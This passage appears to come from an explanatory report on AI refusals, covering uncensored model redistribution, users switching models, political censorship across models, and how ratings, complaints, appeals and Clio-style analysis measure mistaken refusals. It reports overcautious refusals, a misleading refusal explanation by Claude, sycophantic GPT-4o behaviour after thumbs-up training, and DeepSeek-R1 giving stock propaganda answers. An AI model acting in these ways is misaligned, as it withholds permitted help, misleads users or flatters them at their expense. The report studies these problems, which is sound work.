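The copies make the models hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data, but according to 10a Labs, copies remain elsewhere. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, so a hosting site could slow the spread more by acting against a few large redistributors than by pursuing more than 1,000 producers, most of whom have released only one model.

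The researchers also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category included tools designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but it was not limited to crime, as it also included tools for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. They classed the other 75% as ambiguous because those applications could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

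No human checked a sample of the classifications, so the error rate is unknown. The security category is especially hard to judge from a description, as the student defenders' prompts showed. The census leaves out private repositories and other hosting sites, so the true number of models and applications could be considerably higher.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began before the biggest surge in new uncensored models and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a tool and model library for easily running models on a personal computer. 10a Labs concludes that the number of applications depends more on how easy models are to use than on how many exist. This is plausible, but the census doesn't compare these applications with ordinary AI applications, which may have grown just as fast.

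Users don't need to run an uncensored model themselves. Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini, so a customer whose request Claude refuses can try an uncensored model from the same account.

### Why these counts don't measure migration

A repository is a set of files that may have no users, and one person can publish hundreds of them with automated tools. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each. GitHub users give stars to bookmark projects they like, so many of the applications probably have few users.

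Download counts are a closer measure of use but can be even more misleading. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models by tracing which models and training datasets each one came from. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. But it is a general-purpose base model that never had safeguards, and developers build many other kinds of models from it. Most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with a refused request. Including this model and counting compressed copies as models both help explain why the paper's total is so much higher than 10a Labs' count of originals.

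Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download it many times and a single download can supply a website with thousands of users. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications built on uncensored models. One of these, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. That figure counts people, but it doesn't show how many had come from a stricter service. Some may have wanted privacy or a lower price, or may never have used another chatbot.

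The counts also miss people who leave for an ordinary model. Hugging Face clearly switched to GLM-5.2 because of refusals when it investigated its break-in, but GLM-5.2 isn't on any list of uncensored models. Gemini isn't either, so the counts also miss the woman who took her question about prayer there. The letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes another team that compared its experience to Hugging Face's after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests. The news site teiss reported concern that such refusals could drive customers of American AI companies toward Chinese rivals. A few well-described cases make that believable, but they don't show how common it is.

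### Strict on one subject, lax on another

People who switch may also find that the new model refuses requests the old one allowed. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how much refusals depend on the request. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions, yes-or-no political opinions, and material that justified or joked about violence against the authorities.

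Half of the requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other half concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The researchers repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 replies. They counted evasions, such as a flyer that praised its target, as refusals.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticizing the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the other places. Refusal rates for the other two kinds of request were nearly the same for both groups of places. The table shows five of the models. It describes the results for political opinions in words because the Board gives no exact rates for them in its text.

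| Model | Critical material, permissive places | Critical material, restrictive places | Refused political opinions | Refused violent material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | Very often | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | Almost never | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | Almost never | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | Almost never | Over 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | Often | Over 97% |

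Gemini 3 Flash was a good choice for someone who wanted a flyer criticising the Thai king but a poor one for a political opinion, while DeepSeek-R1 was the reverse. Grok 4 Fast came closest to being permissive across all types of request, but it still refused most of the violent ones. The tests used only seven prompt templates, all in English, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so consumer apps may behave differently.

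A refusal is often a poor guide to where the user should go next. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer criticising Turkey's president, and in one reply said it couldn't target political figures in any country. But it made all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. A user who believed its explanation might give up or look for a model with no limits, even though another mainstream model would have made the flyer.

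People who leave an American service for a Chinese model may run into different refusals. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses "local censorship" for refusals that are specific to one model and reflect its owner's policies, such as refusing to discuss the history of Tiananmen Square. It distinguishes these from "global censorship", meaning refusals that most models share, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon.

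The researchers collected questions about topics that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, using posts from Reddit and Twitter and questions written by GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept those that DeepSeek's R1 censored. This left about 10,030 questions. Because of this selection, the number doesn't show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

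A user who counted only open refusals would think R1 was far less restricted than it is. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Asked about the origins of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

Naseh and colleagues found the same behaviour when they ran the model on their own machines, so it was part of the model and not just a filter on DeepSeek's website. Users who download an open-weight model can choose where to run it, but they still get the developer's choices with it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found some censorship in all of them, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

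A journalist who switches to a Chinese model because an American one wouldn't discuss hacking could get fewer refusals but worse answers about China. A security team that switches to read attack logs may never notice this problem.

### How much a refusal still prevents

People sometimes argue that refusing is pointless because a determined user will go elsewhere. Criminologists call this problem displacement, which means that blocking an act in one place may only move it to another. How much displacement matters depends on two numbers, the share of refused users who switch and the share of switchers who then succeed:

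harmful requests stopped = harmful requests refused × (1 − share who switch × share of switchers who succeed)

Suppose a model refuses 100 people who want help with something harmful. If 30 of them switch to a less restricted model and half of those get the help, the refusal still stops 85. Switching has reduced the benefit of the refusal by 15%, which is far from cancelling it. Even if all 30 succeeded, the refusal would stop 70.

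In this invented example, the other 70 people all give up, though some would probably reword the request. Everyone in the example is also equally dangerous, but people who take the trouble to switch may be more determined and cause more harm. If each of the 15 would do five times as much harm as each of the other 85, the refusal would prevent about 53% of the total harm, which is still a large benefit but much less than 85%.

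The share of users who succeed depends on what they want to do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in two security evaluations and cost roughly half as much to run. Someone who switches for that kind of work may lose little, so the estimate that half succeed could be too low. For a task that only the best closed models can do, it could be far too high. Refusals therefore prevent the most when the refusing model is well ahead of the alternatives, and a developer has less reason to refuse something that many other models will do equally well.

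The calculation changes when harmless users also switch. Suppose the same safeguard also refuses 900 people with legitimate requests, and 30% of them move to an uncensored model. Those 270 people lose every other safeguard too, including ones unrelated to their request. If one in 100 of them later has a mental health crisis, two or three people will face it with a chatbot that may never suggest outside help and may answer a dangerous question.

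The original developer would also be unable to see what users do after they switch. A model on someone's own computer sends no chat logs to a company, so nobody can notice a pattern of misuse or learn from a failed safeguard. The developer also can't easily tell whether a refused user who never comes back switched models or accepted the refusal.

The harm is much smaller if people move to another mainstream service, or use an uncensored model for one blocked story and then return. The engineer who finished a security review with GLM 5.3 probably gave up very little protection. But when people leave for good, most of the avoidable harm comes from false positives. A more precise safeguard that refused only 450 harmless people would lead 135 to leave instead of 270, and would still stop the same 85 harmful requests.

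### Communities that moved after a ban

Social media offers better data on displacement, because researchers can see what people post before and after they move. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most users from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017.

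The researchers compared more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They also followed people who kept the same username, 8,651 from the first community and 286 from the second. The table shows the main changes.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
| Daily posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Posts by a typical user followed across both sites | −43% | −31% |
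| Share of toxic posts about the group's usual targets | +42% | No clear change |

Both communities shrank after the ban, and fewer newcomers joined. The remaining users seemed more active mostly because the ban had removed casual members. The users whom the researchers could follow had been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving.

Selection doesn't fully explain the rise in toxicity in r/The_Donald. Among users who had written at least one toxic post on each site, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%. Users of r/Incels showed no clear rise in toxicity, though hostile language rose by about 10% among those the researchers could follow. "Smaller but more extreme" is therefore a fair description of r/The_Donald but only partly true of r/Incels. The study followed only the official new websites, so it doesn't cover people who went elsewhere.

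Many people who move to a less restricted platform keep using the old one. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that people who used both Reddit and a fringe site behaved worse on Reddit after a ban. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) found that people were more likely to post on a fringe site if they had interacted with others who had already moved there. AI users could behave similarly. Someone might keep ChatGPT for work, use an uncensored model for everything else, and recommend that model to friends on Reddit.

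The comparison suggests, encouragingly, that inconvenience deters people from moving. Even a move organised by the community's leaders lost most of the daily activity, so many chatbot users who are refused probably won't follow a link to an unfamiliar service either. But forums lose their appeal partly because members don't come along, and an uncensored model works just as well however few people use it. Shrinking communities are therefore weak evidence that uncensored models will struggle to keep their users. The evidence on toxicity is also hard to apply to chatbots, because forum members encourage each other and a private chatbot user has only the model's replies.

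### The missing figures for AI

No published study provides either of the two shares in the displacement calculation. The closest measurement of leaving comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, which used chat logs to estimate how refusals affect whether a person sends another message. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely, and for the rest it had no clear effect. But a person who ends a conversation may return an hour later, and the logs don't record whether they asked another model in the meantime. Even for companion apps, where departures were unusually visible, there is no count of people who left because of a filter.

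People with harmful requests may also switch more or less often than people with harmless ones, and the true rates are unknown. The calculation above assumed 30% for both groups. A fraudster has a strong reason to keep looking, but a nurse with a legitimate question may need an answer just as much and be more annoyed by the refusal. Nobody has followed people with harmless requests for long enough after they switched to learn whether they came to harm that their old service would have prevented.

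Developers could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 and cut mistaken blocks, so it could compare cancellations before and after the change. If biology users cancelled less often afterwards, and other users didn't, the old filter had probably been driving some biology users away. The company could then ask a sample of former customers which model they use now and whether they still use Claude for anything. People with harmful purposes would have little reason to answer honestly, so the survey would mostly measure departures caused by false positives, which are the ones a developer can do most to prevent.

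## Ratings, votes and chat logs as evidence about refusals

Developers seldom survey people who have left, so they mostly judge their safeguards by which replies current users vote for, what messages they send next, and which buttons they press. These mainly show whether the user was pleased. Even a safeguard that makes no mistakes will displease the people it stops, so displeasure alone doesn't show how often a safeguard is wrong.

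### Votes against refusals

The largest set of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which also supplied the data for Kireyev and Vitorino's market model. Pasch analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site, where users can declare a tie. Pasch excluded longer conversations because users might have been clarifying their requests or attempting jailbreaks.

Pasch used 3,500 hand-labelled replies to train a classifier that separated refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, where the model lacked the information or ability to help. The classifier then labelled the remaining replies. Refusals that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. Other categories covered disclaimers, in which the model voiced a reservation but attempted the task anyway. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing.

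| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement on the user, while a technical one only tells the user what the model can't do. The quality of the competing answer may matter too. If one model replies that it can't look up today's gold price and the other gives a price, the user has some reason to distrust the price. But when one model refuses on ethical grounds, the other has often just done what the user asked.

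Ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer (a measure of how much replies typically vary), and 1.6 points more often when their wording was one standard deviation closer to the prompt. People probably liked the reasons and alternatives that longer refusals have room for, rather than the length itself.

People also seemed more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly risky. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it didn't. But these are raw percentages, and the other model was probably also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt. Some of this tolerance may only reflect cases where both models refused and voters had no answer to choose over the refusal.

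The most useful result for developers is that the filter found nothing to flag in 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these prompts were requests for light-hearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. These 1,859 refusals are a good place to look for false positives, but some may be justified, because the filter can miss harmful requests.

Votes are a poor guide to which refusals were mistakes, because the voter is the person who wanted the answer. Even when the filter flagged a prompt for illegal activity, the refusal lost 34% of the time and won 15%. But every comparison in the data has a vote, so votes, unlike complaints, capture the views of people who would never write to a company.

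### AI judges are more forgiving

Developers often use AI models instead of people to judge replies. On the same Arena comparisons, GPT-4o chose the ethical refusal 31% of the time and Llama 3 70B 27%, compared with 8% for human voters. Part of this gap arises because the AI judges rated fewer comparisons as ties, which the table leaves out.

| Judge | Chose the ethical refusal | Chose the technical refusal |
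|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

The AI judges rated technical refusals much as people did, but rated ethical refusals far more favourably. They may have learned this from safety training, which teaches a model that refusing is sometimes right. That training could make them better than an annoyed user at recognising a correct refusal, or make them approve of needless ones, and the comparisons don't show which. Some of the reward models in Zheng's experiment showed a similar tendency. A developer who replaces human votes with an AI judge may therefore swap a bias against refusals for one in favour of them.

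### What people type next

A user's next message can also contain feedback, such as a correction or thanks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for this feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. From each collection they took 1,000 exchanges that had drawn praise, 1,000 that had drawn complaints and 1,000 at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the models' replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, with no meaningful difference between praise and complaints. Liu and colleagues conclude that users mostly react to poor answers, not to refusals.

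That is probably true of feedback as a whole, but it doesn't show that refused users rarely complain. Fewer than ten of the 1,000 exchanges were refusals, which is too few to compare. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and in conversations they had fully labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. People who leave after a refusal send no next message, and Kireyev's results suggest that refusals by some models do make people leave.

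Prompts that led to praise from users were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users thanking the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were attempting jailbreaks and praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. Training a model to earn more of that praise would weaken its safeguards. But a developer could use the praise to look for requests the model should have refused, which are otherwise hard to find because users who got harmful help have no reason to complain.

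### Training on complaints about refusals

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when developers learn directly from users' reactions. The researchers first had an AI model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% carried no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they noticed that some users had complained about correct refusals.

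They then trained reward models on about 186,000 WildChat replies, each with a label for how satisfied the user seemed. Before training, they had the AI model look for complaints about justified refusals. It found about 572, or 0.3% of the data, and the researchers corrected those labels. To measure the effect, they also trained a version of their smaller model without these corrections. They tested both versions by having them pick the better of two replies to each test prompt.

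| Version | Picked the refusal when the prompt was sensitive | Picked the helpful answer when the prompt was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the uncorrected version had learned to prefer answers even when refusing was right. This is the best available evidence of what happens when a developer takes complaints about refusals at face value. However, the corrected version preferred a refusal for 28% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the uncorrected one.

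These few labels had a surprisingly large effect. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so those 572 examples may have supplied much of what the model learned about them. An AI model also decided which refusals were justified, and if it was as lenient as the judges in the Arena comparisons, it may have labeled some bad refusals as justified. That could help explain why the corrected version refused too often.

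### Counting second attempts

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to measure how often WildChat users try again. It classed 26.5% of user messages as re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refined the request or said what was wrong, and 4.8% as re-attempts that only repeated the prompt. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were re-attempts with feedback.

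Excluding opening messages, about 43% of messages are re-attempts. Peng's classifier labeled only 17% of follow-ups in the same collection negative. The two figures probably differ because they measure different things, since someone who asks for more detail is trying again but isn't really complaining. A developer can learn little about safeguards from either figure, because if refusals are under 1% of WildChat replies, at most about 3% of the re-attempts can have come straight after one.

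The categories also hide some workarounds. Jin and colleagues counted a substantial rewrite of the original prompt as a new request rather than a re-attempt, so a completely reworded version of a refused question would be counted in the largest category. To learn about refusals, a developer would have to start with the refusals and look at what users did next.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbots often let users rate replies, and OpenAI once gave those ratings too much weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

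OpenAI trained this update with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. But it did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company released it on 24 and 25 April. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

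In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to hold back a model that behaved badly even when user tests looked good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage the buttons caused. OpenAI also didn't say whether the update made the model refuse less. But a refusal is about the least agreeable reply a model can give, so a training signal that favours agreeable replies would probably discourage refusals.

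Users also press rating buttons before they know how things turned out. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, describes a group of about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately. A thumbs-up on one of those drafts would have stayed in the data as a success. A refusal can likewise be recorded as a failure even if the user later comes to value it. The man who later wished he had followed ChatGPT's advice to get help might well have pressed thumbs-down at the time.

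### Why counting complaints misleads

Suppose a safeguard refuses one request from each of 1,000 users, and 200 of those refusals are mistaken. Wrongly refused users have a better reason to complain, so 10% of them do, compared with 5% of the rightly refused. The developer gets 60 complaints, of which 20 are valid. Suppose instead that half of the wrongly refused users leave without complaining and 10% of the other half complain, while the rate among the rightly refused stays at 5%. The developer then gets 50 complaints, of which 10 are valid.

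| | Refusals | Complaints if everyone stays | Complaints if half of the wrongly refused leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Rightly refused | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 50 |
| Share that were mistaken | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The safeguard is equally bad in both cases, but in the second it looks better, with fewer complaints and a smaller share of valid ones. This is the selection effect at work. (The 20% in the last column matches the true error rate only because of the numbers chosen.)

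Investigating every complaint wouldn't fix this. The developer would learn that 20 of the 60 were valid, but a much better safeguard could produce the same result. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals were mistaken, and 40% of the users who received them complained along with about 4% of the others, the developer would again get 20 valid complaints and 40 invalid ones. The complaints would look the same even though the share of mistaken refusals had fallen from 20% to 5%.

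A developer can respond badly to these complaints in two opposite ways. It can loosen the safeguard until the complaints stop, which would correct the 20 mistakes but also give harmful help to 40 of the people who complained, and to others who made the same requests and never complained. Or it can ignore all the complaints because two thirds of them are invalid, which would leave the 200 mistaken refusals in place. Peng's two reward models show roughly what each response looks like in practice, although the corrected model was much more balanced than a developer who ignored everybody.

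As with the #keep4o posts, the content of a complaint is usually more useful than the number of people who made it. A single report that a filter blocks questions about blood test results may reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. A developer can confirm it in minutes by trying a few such questions.

### Appeals

In an appeal, a user asks the provider to review one decision. This needs less surveillance than the other remedies because the user chooses to raise the case and can expect somebody to read it. But it reaches only people who are willing to make the effort.

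The best published figures are for banned accounts rather than refused messages. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. So people appealed about 3.5% of the bans, and about 10.6% of the appeals succeeded.

The number of mistaken bans could lie almost anywhere between two estimates. The lower one counts only successful appeals, which amount to 0.4% of all bans. It is probably too low, because some wrongly banned people will have given up or opened an account elsewhere. The higher one, about 1.2 million, assumes that the other bans were wrong as often as the ones people appealed. It is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, as do the operators of automated accounts.

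The total is hard to interpret too. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year, so the number rose almost eightfold in six months. Outsiders can't tell from these counts whether misuse grew, enforcement became stricter, or somebody created many spam accounts.

If so few people appeal the loss of an account, even fewer will appeal one refused message, and most of the tools that Gao and colleagues examined didn't clearly explain how to appeal. Appeals therefore can't measure how often the safeguard is wrong. They are still worth offering because they give wrongly refused people a remedy and the developer detailed examples from people who have explained their purpose.

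### Tracking rephrased requests

Software could find many of the people who never complain by looking for a refusal followed by a similar request. To find satisfied users, Peng and colleagues used embeddings to connect messages on the same subject within two turns of each other. A developer could connect refused requests with their rewordings in the same way, then count how often people try again on each topic and how often they succeed.

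If many people get an answer about a medicine after adding one sentence of context, the safeguard probably refuses the shorter version too readily. But people who disguise harmful requests produce much the same pattern. Developers can use the counts to choose which topics to examine, but a person or an automated system then has to review the content to tell the two kinds of workaround apart.

The tracking isn't very intrusive within one conversation, because the provider already has both messages and a program can compare them without anyone reading them. Following people from one conversation to the next is more intrusive, but the provider would have to do it to detect users who start a new chat after a refusal. The provider would also make its evidence less reliable if it used these records to restrict people who try again, because honest users who knew about this would have a reason to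 stop explaining themselves and to take the question elsewhere.

### Analysing use without reading the chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study what people do with Claude while keeping staff away from their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
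2. Software groups similar summaries together and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a short description of each group.
4. A final model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio shows analysts a description of each group of conversations and the group's size. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, it reconstructed the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to repeat the analysis after every change to a safeguard.

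Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged it. Groups with many flags but low scores were likely false positives, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions close to security or networking, and discussions of the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about role-play without limits.

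Anthropic found these problems without relying on complaints, so this approach avoids much of the selection effect. The classifiers' flags aren't the same as refusals, but Clio can also show what fraction of each group of conversations Claude refused. The main weakness of the comparison is that it only reveals disagreements between AI systems. The researchers treated Claude's scores as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that Claude shared with the classifiers. Clio also can't establish what a user intended, and it misses rare events, because one case of extreme misuse doesn't form a group.

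Clio's privacy protections depend on what it is used for. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This makes sense for catching a network of spammers. But a developer can learn that a filter keeps flagging CVs without identifying anyone, so it could leave every protection on when looking for false positives.

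### Letting outsiders use the data

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let others use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Oxford's early results link refusals or disagreement by Claude to pushback from users, but this doesn't show whether the refusals were right.

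Anthropic removed or edited descriptions in this data of how people got around its safeguards. The changes affected 2% to 3% of the groups in each study and 3% to 4% of the conversations. Anthropic had a good reason, since publishing the methods would help others copy them. But the gap limits research on workarounds, and outsiders have to depend on Anthropic's own account of how well its safeguards work.

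Errors are also harder to catch when people can't read the chats. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes assume the worst about users. If a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even in ordinary conversations. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. A question about why people reworded refused requests could easily go wrong in the same way, unless Claude could answer that nothing notable had happened.

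People disagree about how private this is. Anthropic had specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they couldn't. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attack could make a local copy of Clio leak private medical details from artificial chats, and they argue that the audit doesn't rule out such an attack on the real system. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth attempting. Users still give up some privacy, though less than if staff read their conversations, and nobody asks them before each study.

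### Expert review of random refusals

A developer can estimate how often a safeguard's refusals are wrong by having experts judge a random sample of all of them, whether or not anybody complained. In the invented example, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of the true 20%. A sample of that size works about equally well for a safeguard that has refused ten million requests.

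The experts won't always agree, as OpenAI found with its clinicians. They would also have no more evidence of a stranger's motives than the model had, so they would be judging whether the refusal was reasonable given what the user had written. That is a fair standard for a safeguard, and a count of complaints can't show whether a refusal met it.

Random review is much worse at finding false negatives. If one answer in 10,000 gives harmful help, a random sample of 400 answers has about a 4% chance of including one. A developer has to search for these answers where they are likely to be, such as in groups of conversations that Clio has marked as concerning, or in conversations where users praised the model for going along with something improper.

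The larger objection is privacy. Refused conversations are more likely than others to be about health, sex, violence or crime. The AI Dungeon players who learned that staff might read their stories felt badly betrayed. Having experts read 400 conversations affects few people, but those people would not have chosen it. The provider could remove names and show the experts only the messages they need, but it can't remove much without losing the context needed to judge whether a refusal was right.

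A more respectful approach is for the provider to pick refusals at random and ask those users whether an expert may read the exchange. Some would decline, and they may differ from those who agree, so part of the selection effect would return. But the provider would know how many had declined. If 30% did, and experts judged 20% of the remaining refusals to be mistaken, the overall rate of mistaken refusals would be between 14% and 44%, before allowing for chance. A tool like Clio could help narrow that range by showing whether the people who declined had asked about different subjects.
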